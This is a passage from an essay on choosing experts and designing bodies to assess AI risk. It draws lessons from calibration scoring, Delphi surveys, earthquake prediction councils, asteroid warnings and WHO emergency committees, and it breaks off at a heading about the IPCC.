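| Candidate | Best placed to judge | Main reason for caution | Reasonable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Whether a current model has a dangerous ability | Her funders expect serious risks | Assessor of threshold claims, with a critic checking her tests |
| Developer's engineer | How the company trained the model and what tools it had | Shares, and a contract that limits what he may disclose | Witness on his employer's models, without a vote |
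| Sceptical professor | Whether a general argument about machine learning holds up | Little contact with the newest models | Member or reviewer on slow, contested risks |

Bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot. Goldman notes that a research community competing for money may exaggerate the strength of its evidence, especially to outsiders, and novices will have trouble noticing because the experts they might ask belong to the same community. This suspicion applies to AI safety research and to all other AI research that depends on grants or investors.

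### When experience produces reliable judgement

Goldman thinks a past record may be the best evidence a novice can get. He argues that novices can check one without already knowing the right answers, because claims can become easy to check with time. Almost nobody today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can conclude that she knows something they do not.

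Many candidates have no such record, so founders need to know when experience can be trusted without one. Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors in human judgement, and Gary Klein, known for his work on the skilled intuition of professionals, expected to disagree. But their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concludes that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, a good player loses many hands, but the best moves reliably improve the odds.

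Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that decision-making expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions. Mizrahi is more pessimistic in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' and that experts have much the same cognitive biases. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the poor results come mostly from fields where experts get little useful feedback. Both are reasons not to accept a title or years of service as proof of good judgement when choosing members of a body that will assess frontier AI risk.

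The safety researcher gets good feedback on part of her work. When she guesses that a model can break into a test server, she finds out within hours whether she is right, and she may have done this hundreds of times. Her intuition about such tasks deserves some weight, although each new generation of models changes the environment in which she developed it. The engineer also learns quickly whether a change to the training method improved a score.

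A professor with thirty years in the field may be confident that AI will remain controllable, while someone else is confident that it will escape control within a decade. Neither has had feedback on a forecast of this kind, and without past cases nobody has been able to learn which early signs matter. The professor's experience does not help much here because he has seen AI develop only once, so his confidence has the same weakness as the other person's. An assessment body can still ask such people for long-range forecasts, but it should examine their reasons and not rely on their instinct.

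### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, devised a way to measure experts' calibration before anyone relies on their forecasts. The organisers ask each expert a set of questions to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, the expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which the expert thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. For example, an expert asked how many of 200 programming tasks a model completed might answer 60, 90 and 130.

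These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should on average find 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values in the four ranges. Cooke's formula measures how far the actual counts depart from this:

D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2 × N × D)

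Here p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), s₁ to s₄ are the observed shares, ln is the natural logarithm and N is the number of questions. An empty range adds zero to D. The variable χ² has a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which roughly describes how large 2 × N × D would be by luck alone. The score is therefore approximately the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

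| True values in the four ranges, out of 20 | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.044 | About 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.154 | About 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.511 | About 0.0001 |

In the last row, every share is 0.25, so D is 0.5 × ln(5) + 0.5 × ln(5/9), or 0.511. Multiplying by 40 gives 20.4, and a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 20.4 about once in 7,000 times. This expert's ranges, from the lowest number to the highest, should have contained 18 of the 20 true values but contained only 10. The expert was severely overconfident, and a minister could not have detected this from an interview.

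An expert could avoid such a result by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the ranges are, and narrower ranges score higher. Each expert's weight in the combined forecast is the product of the two scores. Anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight.

Twenty questions can expose gross overconfidence, but they cannot separate good experts from slightly better ones. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 missed twice as often as expected and still scored 0.62. The questions also have to resemble those the body will face. For threshold claims about AI, organisers could use unpublished test results, such as how many flaws a model found in a piece of software, as long as no candidate has seen them. For loss of control within a decade, no similar questions have known answers. A good score on other subjects would show that a candidate knows how to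 express uncertainty, which is useful, but not that they have any insight into that risk.

### How AI experts have forecast so far

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent attempt to collect expert judgement on AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see a summary of the others' answers, and may then revise their own. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

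To enter, a person needed at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Relevant roles included jobs at an AI research laboratory, in a government AI agency, or at a university with a focus on AI governance or risk. The safety researcher would qualify, and the engineer probably would too. The professor might not, because his publications are about machine learning and he regards catastrophic risk as a distraction. The criteria exclude people who know little about AI risk, but they can also exclude a knowledgeable sceptic who never thought the subject worth studying.

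Experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm for each risk they knew about. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things like democracy. If organisations and governments took no additional precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. The average for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, falling to 12% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions.

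Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability across the 18 risks, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. Combining the estimates as if the risks were independent could therefore mislead. If each had a 10% chance, that calculation would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion is also a much lower threshold than human extinction. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, so the two sets of numbers do not describe the same event.

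Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they recruited risk specialists rather than forecasters with a record of accuracy. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and each expert rated only the risks closest to their own work. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters, people who have repeatedly made unusually accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues find their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude, but a difference that large can change a decision. A precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking if the probability of that loss is 20%, but not if it is 2%.

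A comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute weakens the case for having superforecasters judge AI risk while specialists only explain the technology. In a 2022 tournament, the institute asked both groups how quickly AI would improve. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard benchmarks, the superforecasters by more.

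Outcomes with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happen, so the Olympiad result alone cannot discredit anyone. Together, though, the results suggest that general forecasting skill was not enough in a field changing this fast. The specialists were better at forecasting how capable AI would become, but the tournament's forecasts of catastrophe also depend on much else, including how people use AI and how well they defend themselves, so a specialist could be right about capabilities and still be wrong about catastrophe.

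There is no good way yet to check whether accurate short-term forecasters of AI are also accurate over decades, because the long-term forecasts have not come due. Some skills should carry over, such as revising a belief when evidence arrives and giving wide ranges when little is known, but others may not. For example, extending a trend can predict next year's benchmark scores well, but it will fail if the trend breaks or if a capable model behaves in a new way. Short-term accuracy is therefore more useful for excluding badly overconfident people than for deciding which of the remaining candidates is right about the long term.

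### When agreement is evidence

If ten experts support a warning and two reject it, a minister will be inclined to follow the ten. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show when this is a mistake. Let H be the claim that the warning is true, X an expert who supports it, and Y a second expert who agrees. The strength of their combined evidence is:

[P(X supports H, if H is true) / P(X supports H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

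Suppose the minister starts with a 10% belief in the warning, and X would support it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The first ratio is 4, which raises the minister's belief to about 31%. If Y is equally reliable and reaches a view independently, the second ratio is also 4, and the belief rises to 64%. But if Y follows X 90% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the second ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 31%, even if a hundred more such followers agree.

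Experts' agreement can count as evidence even if they don't work in complete isolation. Goldman allows for an expert, Y, who accepts X's reasons after looking for faults in them. If Y would agree with X 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement raises the minister's belief to 40%. A small group of reliable experts who think for themselves can therefore provide stronger evidence than a large group who follow a few leaders.

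Experts on frontier AI can influence one another in many ways. Employees of one company see the same internal results and hear the same explanations. Safety researchers may have gone through the same training programmes, received money from the same donors and based their forecasts on the same chart from METR. Sceptical professors may share a teacher or a theory of intelligence. In each case, counting the experts who agree overstates the evidence. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who would be expected to disagree, for instance if a sceptical professor examines a safety researcher's test and confirms that the model broke into a server.

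The Delphi method deliberately lets experts influence one another, which can correct misunderstandings but makes their final agreement harder to interpret. A body that uses it should publish the first-round answers, since those are the closest to independent opinions. Experts don't agree much on some questions. When Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to choose three main concerns from a list of 24 risks, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 27% of the responses. Random choice would have put each risk in 12.5% of them.

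### Who has to prove what

In 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with present harms. It called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and suggested that this helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) objected that the editors had dismissed the concerns of leading AI scientists without comparable expertise on their side. He argued that the editors could not have known the scientists were wrong, least of all with the certainty needed to dismiss them, though he did not claim that the scientists were right.

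Price's title is a slogan for a principle close to the cost-loss rule: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. He concludes that setting aside a catastrophic risk from AI requires a much higher standard of proof than investigating it. He would therefore be sceptical of very dismissive experts, even those who know the field well.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows what can happen when the wrong people's estimate prevails. Engineers who had worked on the seals of its booster rockets warned against launching in freezing weather, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers later told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100. As Price acknowledges,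 it was unusually clear who the experts on *Challenger* were. Expertise is harder to identify among people who warn about future AI, because they cannot have built the systems they are worried about.

Price's criticism of the editorial is largely fair. A financial interest is evidence about a speaker, as Goldman says, but pointing it out doesn't answer the speaker's argument. The concern about interests also applies to both sides, and Price himself had been academic director of two Cambridge centres that study such risks. His principle is less useful for deciding who counts as an expert. Anyone can describe a larger disaster, and if size alone lowered the standard of proof, the most extreme warning would always deserve attention first. Price suggests that the acceptable risk of extinction from AI should be lower than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million.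 No expert on either side could justify such a precise probability for AI. His principle therefore gives officials a strong reason to investigate a severe risk, but it doesn't establish which precaution they should take.

The principle also belongs mainly to risk management. If assessors raise their probability estimate because the loss would be large, and officials then allow for the loss as well, the loss counts twice. An authoritative body should ask both the professor who dismisses the danger and the researcher who fears it for a probability and the reasons for it.

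### A checklist for choosing assessors

1. Write down the claims that the person will judge, and name the specialism each one needs. "AI expert" is not a specialism.
2. Ask what work the candidate has done with current models in the past year. If the answer is none, have two practitioners question the candidate about that work and report whether the conversation was competent.
3. Ask for past predictions that were specific enough to check, including the wrong ones, and check them.
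4. Find out how quickly and clearly the candidate learns of mistakes. Where there is no feedback, judge the reasons for a forecast and give no credit for experience.
5. Set at least 20 questions with answers the candidate cannot know, and score them with Cooke's method. Exclude people who are badly overconfident, but do not rank the others on small differences.
6. Have the candidate explain the best argument against his or her own view, and ask an opponent whether the explanation was fair.
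7. List employers, funders, shareholdings and strong public positions from the past five years. Allow people with a direct stake in a claim to give evidence on it, but not to vote.
8. Compare these lists across the whole panel. If most members share a funder, an employer or a teacher, replace some of them.
9. Check that the entry criteria would admit a well-informed sceptic as well as a well-informed pessimist.
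10. Collect each member's first estimate in private, before any discussion, and keep it on record.
11. Require a probability and reasons from anyone who raises an alarm, and equally from anyone who dismisses one.

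## Designing a body for rapid yes-or-no predictions

Well-chosen experts can judge a prediction correctly and still fail to calm or protect the public. In 1990, the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a panel that advises the American government on earthquake predictions, correctly rejected a forecast that had frightened much of the Midwest, but schools kept announcing closures. The council's rules, and the reasons they were not enough that year, are a good starting point for anyone setting up a body to judge rapid predictions.

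### The American earthquake council

The council was set up in 1979 under the authority of the *Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act of 1977*, according to Frizzell's *Proceedings of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (1994). The council's page on the US Geological Survey website, *National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC)*, instead gives 1980. That is the year of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 96-472*, which frees the council from having to announce its meetings in advance when it evaluates a prediction. No clause in that law sets the council up, so it must already have existed.

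Under the same law, the council evaluates a prediction, the director of the Geological Survey decides whether to issue it, and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency recommends what residents and local officials should do. According to Frizzell, the council has a chair, a vice-chair and 8 to 12 other members. The chair may not work for the Survey, and at least half of the members must come from outside it. Working groups do most of the detailed analysis, and council members who serve on a working group do not vote on its results.

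The council defines a prediction as a statement of the time, place and magnitude of a future significant earthquake, with an analysis of the uncertainty in each. The Seismological Society of America also asks for the probability that the earthquake will occur. In *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, the seismologist Jackson argues that predictors should fix the probabilities for stated intervals of time, space and magnitude before a test begins, and adjust nothing while it runs. "A strong earthquake near Memphis in early December" fails this standard because its author can decide afterwards what counts as strong or near. It would pass if it were restated as "a 60% chance of magnitude 6.5 or more within 100 km of Memphis between 1 and 5 December", because anyone could then check on 6 December whether such an earthquake had occurred.

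Such criteria keep out vague claims, but a precise claim can still rest on a bad model. In the 1980s the council endorsed a forecast that a moderate earthquake would strike near Parkfield, California, around 1988 and before 1993. Earthquakes there had come at fairly regular intervals, although the forecasters had excluded one that came early, in 1934, from their calculation. The earthquake did not strike until 2004. Frizzell records that a group reviewing the forecast in 1993 concluded that it should have included the probability that the model's assumptions were correct.

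Suppose a model gives an event a 95% chance, but reviewers think the model is only 60% likely to be right and would put the chance at 20% if it is wrong. The overall probability is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20%, or 65%. If the body publishes 95%, it leaves out its own doubts about the model.

### Browning's prediction

Iben Browning was a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology who gave popular lectures linking tides to volcanoes, the weather and wars. He gave a 50% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 would strike the New Madrid region, around the Mississippi in southern Missouri, on 2–3 December 1990, give or take two days. The region had suffered three enormous earthquakes in the winter of 1811–12. In *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*, Spence, Herrmann and colleagues (1993) put the normal chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake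 there in any two-day period at about 1 in 60,000, which makes Browning's figure roughly 30,000 times higher.

Browning never submitted his claim formally, but it had a date, a place, a magnitude and a probability, so a body that checked only for these would have let it through. The council's working group also examined his reasons. Browning thought an unusually strong tidal pull would trigger the earthquake. The group used his own method and found that the pull would be only 0.6% stronger than a peak in 1982 and slightly weaker than one in 1964, and no significant earthquake had struck on either date. Ordinary changes in air pressure often put more stress on the ground than these tides do. The 1811–12 earthquakes had also begun before the high tides that Browning thought had caused them.

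His supporters relied mostly on his record. He said he had predicted the San Francisco Bay earthquake of October 1989 ten days ahead, but a recording of the talk showed that he had named no location and had said only that there would probably be several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more around the world, and perhaps a volcano or two. About 110 earthquakes above magnitude 6 occur each year, so if they come at random, any five-day period has about a 78% chance of at least one.

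Browning also gave roughly even odds to earthquakes in Tokyo and on a fault in California on the same date. An associate reported an 87% chance that at least one of the three would happen, which is the chance of at least one head in three independent coin tosses (1 − 0.5³). But Browning expected the same tide to trigger all three earthquakes, so if he was wrong about the tide, he was likely to be wrong about all of them. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or greater occurred anywhere between 25 November and 10 December.

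### Why the correct verdict came too late

| Date in 1990 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 May | A consortium of state emergency agencies asks the council to evaluate the prediction |
| 18 June | David Stewart, a geophysicist in Missouri, circulates a 13-page memo vouching for Browning's record |
| 21 July | The *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* runs the headline "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously" |
| 20 September | The Geological Survey asks the council for a full evaluation |
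| 26 September | A magnitude 4.7 earthquake shakes the region |
| 18 October | The council and the Survey publish the rejection |
| 3 December | The predicted day passes without an earthquake |

The council could have answered much sooner. Its working group wrote the report in less than two weeks, but 125 days had passed between the consortium's request and the Survey's order for a full evaluation. The council at first declined because it considered the prediction scientifically insignificant. It had treated most of the 300 predictions submitted since 1977 the same way, fully investigating only those it thought had scientific merit. That is a sensible way to ration researchers' time, but officials in Missouri needed an answer even if the science was weak, because the public was frightened.

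Stewart filled the gap. He had a doctorate in geophysics, ran a university centre for earthquake studies and had recently directed the consortium that asked for the evaluation. He said he neither endorsed nor rejected the prediction, but his interest let reporters present it as one side of a scientific debate. Two newspapers revealed only on 21 October that he had promoted a psychic's earthquake prediction in the 1970s, and by then his memo had been circulating for four months.

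Many seismologists did speak out, but separately and often ambiguously. They told reporters that nobody can predict earthquakes and that a damaging one was always possible. Both statements are true, but Spence and colleagues point out that readers took the second to mean that Browning might be right. Saying that the chance was "about 1 in 60,000, the same as for any other two days" would have been clearer. A worried parent could also easily have confused Browning's 50% figure with a genuine estimate in circulation, which gave a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more within the next 15 to 30 years.

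Emergency agencies meant well but made matters worse. Many used the excitement to hand out earthquake safety advice without saying that the prediction was worthless. One official in Sikeston, Missouri, thought Browning was doing a great service even if he was wrong, because people were finally listening. People who want the public to take AI risks seriously will face the same temptation when someone makes a baseless prediction of an AI disaster.

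After the rejection, schools announced closures faster than before. Many closed because state funding depended on attendance and administrators expected parents to keep their children at home. A head teacher who accepted the council's verdict could still have had good reason to close, because other people did not accept it. In Missouri, homeowners paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their insurance, and as many as 40,000 pupils missed school on 3 December. More than 30 television and radio trucks with satellite dishes waited in New Madrid, a town of about 3,300 people.

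Spence and colleagues think that early and repeated rebuttals would have helped. Their best evidence is Memphis, where the local university sent a rebuttal with every preparedness kit and the public seemed calmer than elsewhere. They call this a strong but subjective impression, and one of them directed the university's earthquake centre. Their second case is a false prediction in Peru in 1980–81, where judgement was delayed and the story ran for a year and a half. They propose that press officers alert their managers when coverage of a prediction starts to grow, and that a team of only two to four people then prepare a clear, authoritative answer.

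### L'Aquila in 2009

In Italy, officials responded to an unofficial earthquake predictor within days, but their response did harm. After months of small earthquakes in the city of L'Aquila, Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, began to warn of a large one, based on readings from his home-made radon detectors. Radon is a gas that seeps out of rock, and no scientist has shown that its level reliably predicts earthquakes. A warning attributed to Giuliani for Sulmona, a town about 50 km away, proved wrong at the end of March, and the authorities reported him for spreading alarm.

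On 30 March a magnitude 4.1 earthquake increased fear in L'Aquila. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, arranged for members of the Major Risks Commission, the government's scientific advisers, to meet in the city the next day. In a phone call that investigators recorded in an unrelated inquiry, he described the meeting as a media operation to reassure people. In a meeting of about an hour, the scientists said that nobody could predict earthquakes and that a large one was unlikely in the short term, although they could not rule it out.

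Residents heard a different message before the meeting, when Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the small earthquakes were releasing energy. When the reporter asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine, he agreed. The claim about energy was wrong. Each step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so it would take roughly 2,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4.1 to release as much as one of magnitude 6.3. An earthquake of that size struck early on 6 April and killed 309 people. Relatives later said that some victims would normally have spent the night outdoors after a tremor, as local families had long done, but had stayed in because of the reassurance.

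In October 2012, a court in L'Aquila convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter over 29 of the deaths, and sentenced each to six years in prison. The charge concerned a careless assessment and false reassurance, although many scientists abroad protested that the court had punished their colleagues for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014, appeal judges acquitted the six experts, held De Bernardinis alone responsible for the reassurance and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld the appeal ruling a year later.

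The commission's members were right to reject Giuliani's method, but rejecting it did not establish how likely a large earthquake was. When experts reject a prediction, the best estimate of the risk is what it would have been without the prediction. In Missouri that was 1 in 60,000. In L'Aquila it was higher than usual, because clusters of small earthquakes sometimes precede a large one. The public needed an estimate of that risk, but the officials who called the meeting wanted the experts to discredit Giuliani instead. The experts also let an official speak for them. A body for rapid predictions should therefore publish its own estimate of the risk, in its own words, whenever it rejects somebody else's.

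### Publishing probabilities even when they are low

After the disaster, the Italian government convened an international commission of seismologists. The commission recommended operational earthquake forecasting, in which an official body regularly publishes the short-term probability of earthquakes. It also recommended that authorities decide beforehand what they will do when the probability reaches certain levels.

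Short-term earthquake probabilities are usually small. A cluster of tremors can make a large earthquake hundreds of times more likely and still leave the chance below 1% a day. Suppose the chance of a damaging earthquake in some city is normally 1 in 100,000 a week, and a cluster raises it to 1 in 1,000. Evacuating the city would prove unnecessary in 999 out of 1,000 such weeks, but by the cost-loss rule, someone in an old stone house might reasonably sleep elsewhere for a few nights.

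Regular publication also keeps people from reading meaning into silence. If a body speaks only when it is worried, people will interpret every statement and every gap, and an official under pressure can delay a worrying statement. A body that publishes a figure every week does not have to decide whether the public is ready to hear it, and over the years others can score its record. Critics reply that most people cannot use a probability of 1 in 1,000 and may either panic or stop paying attention. They have a point, but withholding the figure would leave the public with only amateurs' estimates, so the body needs to publish it with a comparison to a normal week and some practical advice.

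American practice has moved in the same direction. As late as 2011, the text of the 1977 Act still included the hope that research could lead to accurate predictions of the time, place and magnitude of earthquakes in selected areas. In 2018, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program*, Congress replaced "predictions" with "forecasts" where the Act describes the Geological Survey's research. NEPEC had already answered questions about nationwide forecasting in its *Letter Report to the USGS Earthquake Hazards Program* (2017). When a cluster of earthquakes began near the southern end of the San Andreas Fault in September 2020, the Survey urgently asked NEPEC which published models to use to calculate the probabilities. NEPEC's task had largely changed from judging individual predictions to checking the methods behind routine forecasts.

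### How astronomers warn of an asteroid

Asteroid warning separates the calculation from the announcement more clearly than any of these earthquake bodies did. Observatories around the world send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which publishes them. Three groups then calculate the chance of an impact with their own software: NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies in California, a European Space Agency centre near Rome, and NEODyS, a service that began at the University of Pisa. They compare results for the most worrying objects, and a large difference would point to an error. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories and space agencies, issues a formal notice if an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. The network agreed this threshold in advance, so nobody has to decide under pressure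 whether a case is serious enough to announce.

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and might have hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

| Date in 2025 | NASA's estimate of the chance of impact |
|---|---|
| 29 January (the network's formal notice) | About 1.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
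| 24 February | 0.004% |

The European estimate peaked at 2.8%, close to NASA's. Both the rise and the later fall came from astronomers narrowing down where the asteroid would be, though many readers took the rise to mean that the danger was growing and the fall to mean that the astronomers had been wrong. Early observations leave a long band of places where the asteroid might be when it passes. If Earth, about 13,000 km wide, lies within a band 1 million km long and all positions along the band are equally likely, the chance of impact is about 1.3%. If better observations shorten the band to 430,000 km and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3%, although the asteroid's path has not changed. Usually a later observation shortens the band so that it no longer includes Earth, and the chance drops almost to zero.

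Sound probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction. When the asteroid's estimated chance of impact was 1.3%, the average of the values it might take next was also 1.3%. The estimate therefore had at most a 42% chance (1.3 ÷ 3.1) of ever reaching 3.1%, and about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3.1% will miss. Astronomers could explain in January that the figure might well rise before it fell. An authoritative body that expects its estimates to move should say so in its first statement, because the same explanation sounds like an excuse if it comes after they have moved.

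### The WHO's emergency committees

The World Health Organization asks experts for a yes-or-no opinion on whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern. The International Health Regulations define such an emergency as an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. For each outbreak, the director-general picks a committee from a roster of experts and makes the decision after hearing its advice. In July 2022, nine members of the committee on mpox opposed a declaration and six supported one, but the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency anyway.

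The WHO made the first such declaration in April 2009, for swine flu. It declared a pandemic in June, governments bought huge quantities of vaccine, and the disease turned out milder than many had feared. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO of exaggerating the threat, and medical journalists reported that some of the WHO's advisers had links to drug companies. The WHO had kept the names of its own committee's members secret to protect them from pressure, so outsiders could not check their interests. A review in 2011 found no sign that companies had influenced the decisions, but criticised the secrecy. The declaration was not necessarily wrong just because the disease turned out mild, since officials have to act on what they know at the time, but the secrecy made it much harder for the WHO to defend its decision.

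In 2014, critics accused the WHO of acting too late on Ebola. It learned of an outbreak in Guinea in March, and in June the charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. The WHO did not convene its emergency committee until August, and more than 900 people had died by the time it declared an emergency on 8 August. Over 11,000 died in the whole epidemic. The committee cannot advise on an outbreak until the director-general convenes it, and governments that fear for their trade and tourism can pressure the director-general over that decision.

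In January 2020 the committee met quickly enough, but on the 22nd and 23rd its members split almost evenly over whether the new coronavirus was an emergency, and the director-general did not declare one. The committee met again on the 30th and recommended a declaration, which he made the same day. An independent panel later concluded that he could have done so at the first meeting. It also found that many governments wasted February by waiting to see what would happen, so an earlier declaration might have changed less than the criticism implies.

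On 23 January 2020, the committee's members complained about having only two choices and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Governments instead added a "pandemic emergency" above the existing level, in amendments that they adopted in June 2024 and that took effect for most countries in September 2025. Negotiators had discussed an early alert below the existing level but dropped the idea. The new level may help to mobilise governments in the worst outbreaks, but it would not have helped the committee in January 2020, when its members were unsure whether the outbreak qualified as an emergency.

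### Which rules carry over to AI

AI assessors have no equivalent of the laws of motion or of the records seismologists use to estimate how often earthquakes occur. An AI body can therefore copy these bodies' procedures more easily than their calculations.

The practice of setting criteria for a valid earthquake prediction carries over to AI almost unchanged, and it matters more there because so many AI terms are vague. A prediction worth reviewing should name the event, the system or type of system, the period, the probability and the evidence that would settle it. For example, the body could review "There is a 20% chance that an AI agent will gain unauthorised access to a hospital's network in Britain by 31 March, as shown by the hospital's logs", but not "A rogue AI will attack soon". The predictor should also give reasons, because Browning's claim was specific enough to pass a test of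 form. The body would then have to say how far it trusts the reasoning, which the Parkfield forecasters did not do.

The body may reject a claim as untestable but should not ignore it. Its duty to answer outsiders should depend on how much attention a claim is getting, or on a request from a public authority, rather than on the claim's scientific merit. This need not take much work. The earthquake council received about 23 predictions a year between 1977 and 1990, and could have sent a short written reply to each with far less effort than the Browning report took. A body for AI may receive many more, some of them written by AI, so two or three staff should sort them and send only the serious or widely reported ones to the members. Outsiders include a developer's employees who report a danger inside the company, and they may have better evidence than any member of the body.

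An official reply can give a crank publicity, which is a reason to keep quiet while hardly anyone has heard of the claim. Once newspapers are covering it, silence no longer protects anyone, as was clear in the summer of 1990.

Deadlines would also be useful for AI claims, though there may be only hours to respond, whereas Browning's prediction left months. The deadline should apply to a first statement, which can be as short as "We have seen the claim but not yet the logs, and we will report again at 6 p.m. tomorrow." Requiring a final verdict within a day would encourage the kind of false certainty that residents heard in L'Aquila. The deadline should run from when someone requests an assessment, so that no official can delay the verdict by not calling a meeting. If the members are split, as the WHO's emergency committee was in January 2020, they should publish the split and set a date for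 their next meeting.

A standing body that nobody has needed for several years can easily lose its members, its legal basis or its habit of meeting. At the council's 1993 meeting, most members' terms were about to expire, and the Survey was arranging short extensions so that someone could respond to an emergency. The council later lapsed, and a notice in Justia's *U.S. Geological Survey 2006* (2006) describes it as recently reconstituted. In 2018 Congress removed the clause that named the council, along with its exemption from the advance-notice rule, yet the Survey still invoked the exemption for the urgent meeting in 2020. In late 2025 the council's page listed no meeting after September 2021.

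An AI body should therefore stagger its members' terms and hold a practice alarm at least once a year. An alert at Parkfield in October 1992 offers some encouragement. Unusual activity there triggered the highest alert level, and although no large earthquake followed, scientists and emergency officials found that their plans worked. AI changes faster than geological faults do, so members also need regular contact with current models. A roster of specialists can supply skills that the standing members lack. The body should publish members' names and interests from the start, which the WHO did not do in 2009.

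Graded levels need the most adaptation. Astronomers can tie a formal notice to a 1% chance because they can calculate the probability. If an AI body adopted the same threshold, its members might not be able to agree whether the chance was 0.5% or 2%. Levels that describe the state of the evidence would be easier to apply.

| Level | What the body has established about the claim |
|---|---|
| Received | It is specific enough to check, but nobody has checked it |
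| Credible | A specialist with no stake in it has found no decisive error |
| Supported | Logs, tests or a second source agree with it |
| Confirmed | Direct evidence shows that the event has begun or happened |

The members should add a probability range at every level, because a credible claim about a power grid may call for faster action than a confirmed one about a minor leak. They should also state what would move the claim to a higher or lower level. This format would have let the WHO's committee give an answer other than yes or no on 23 January.

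Cross-checking works only if at least one group has the original logs or access to the model, because groups that all rely on the same developer's summary cannot tell whether the developer left something out.

Regularly publishing low probabilities is worth trying for a few well-defined events, such as an AI agent breaking into an outside organisation's computers. The incidents of 2026 are a small start to a record of such events. For events that have never happened, the record sets only a loose upper limit on the probability. If nothing has happened in n months, the monthly probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 36 months without a case, it could still be 8%. Even this assumes that the months are comparable, and a new generation of models may make earlier months nearly irrelevant. The first forecasts would therefore be rough, so the body should publish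 them with wide ranges and score them publicly at the end of each month.

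## Designing a panel for slow, contested risks

To judge whether AI will escape human control within a decade, a panel has to read a large and uneven literature, decide which studies to trust, and report how far its members agree, because log files cannot settle the question. It also needs governments to take its answer seriously when they dislike it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, has long done this kind of work and had completed six full assessments by 2023.

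### How the IPCC produces an assessment

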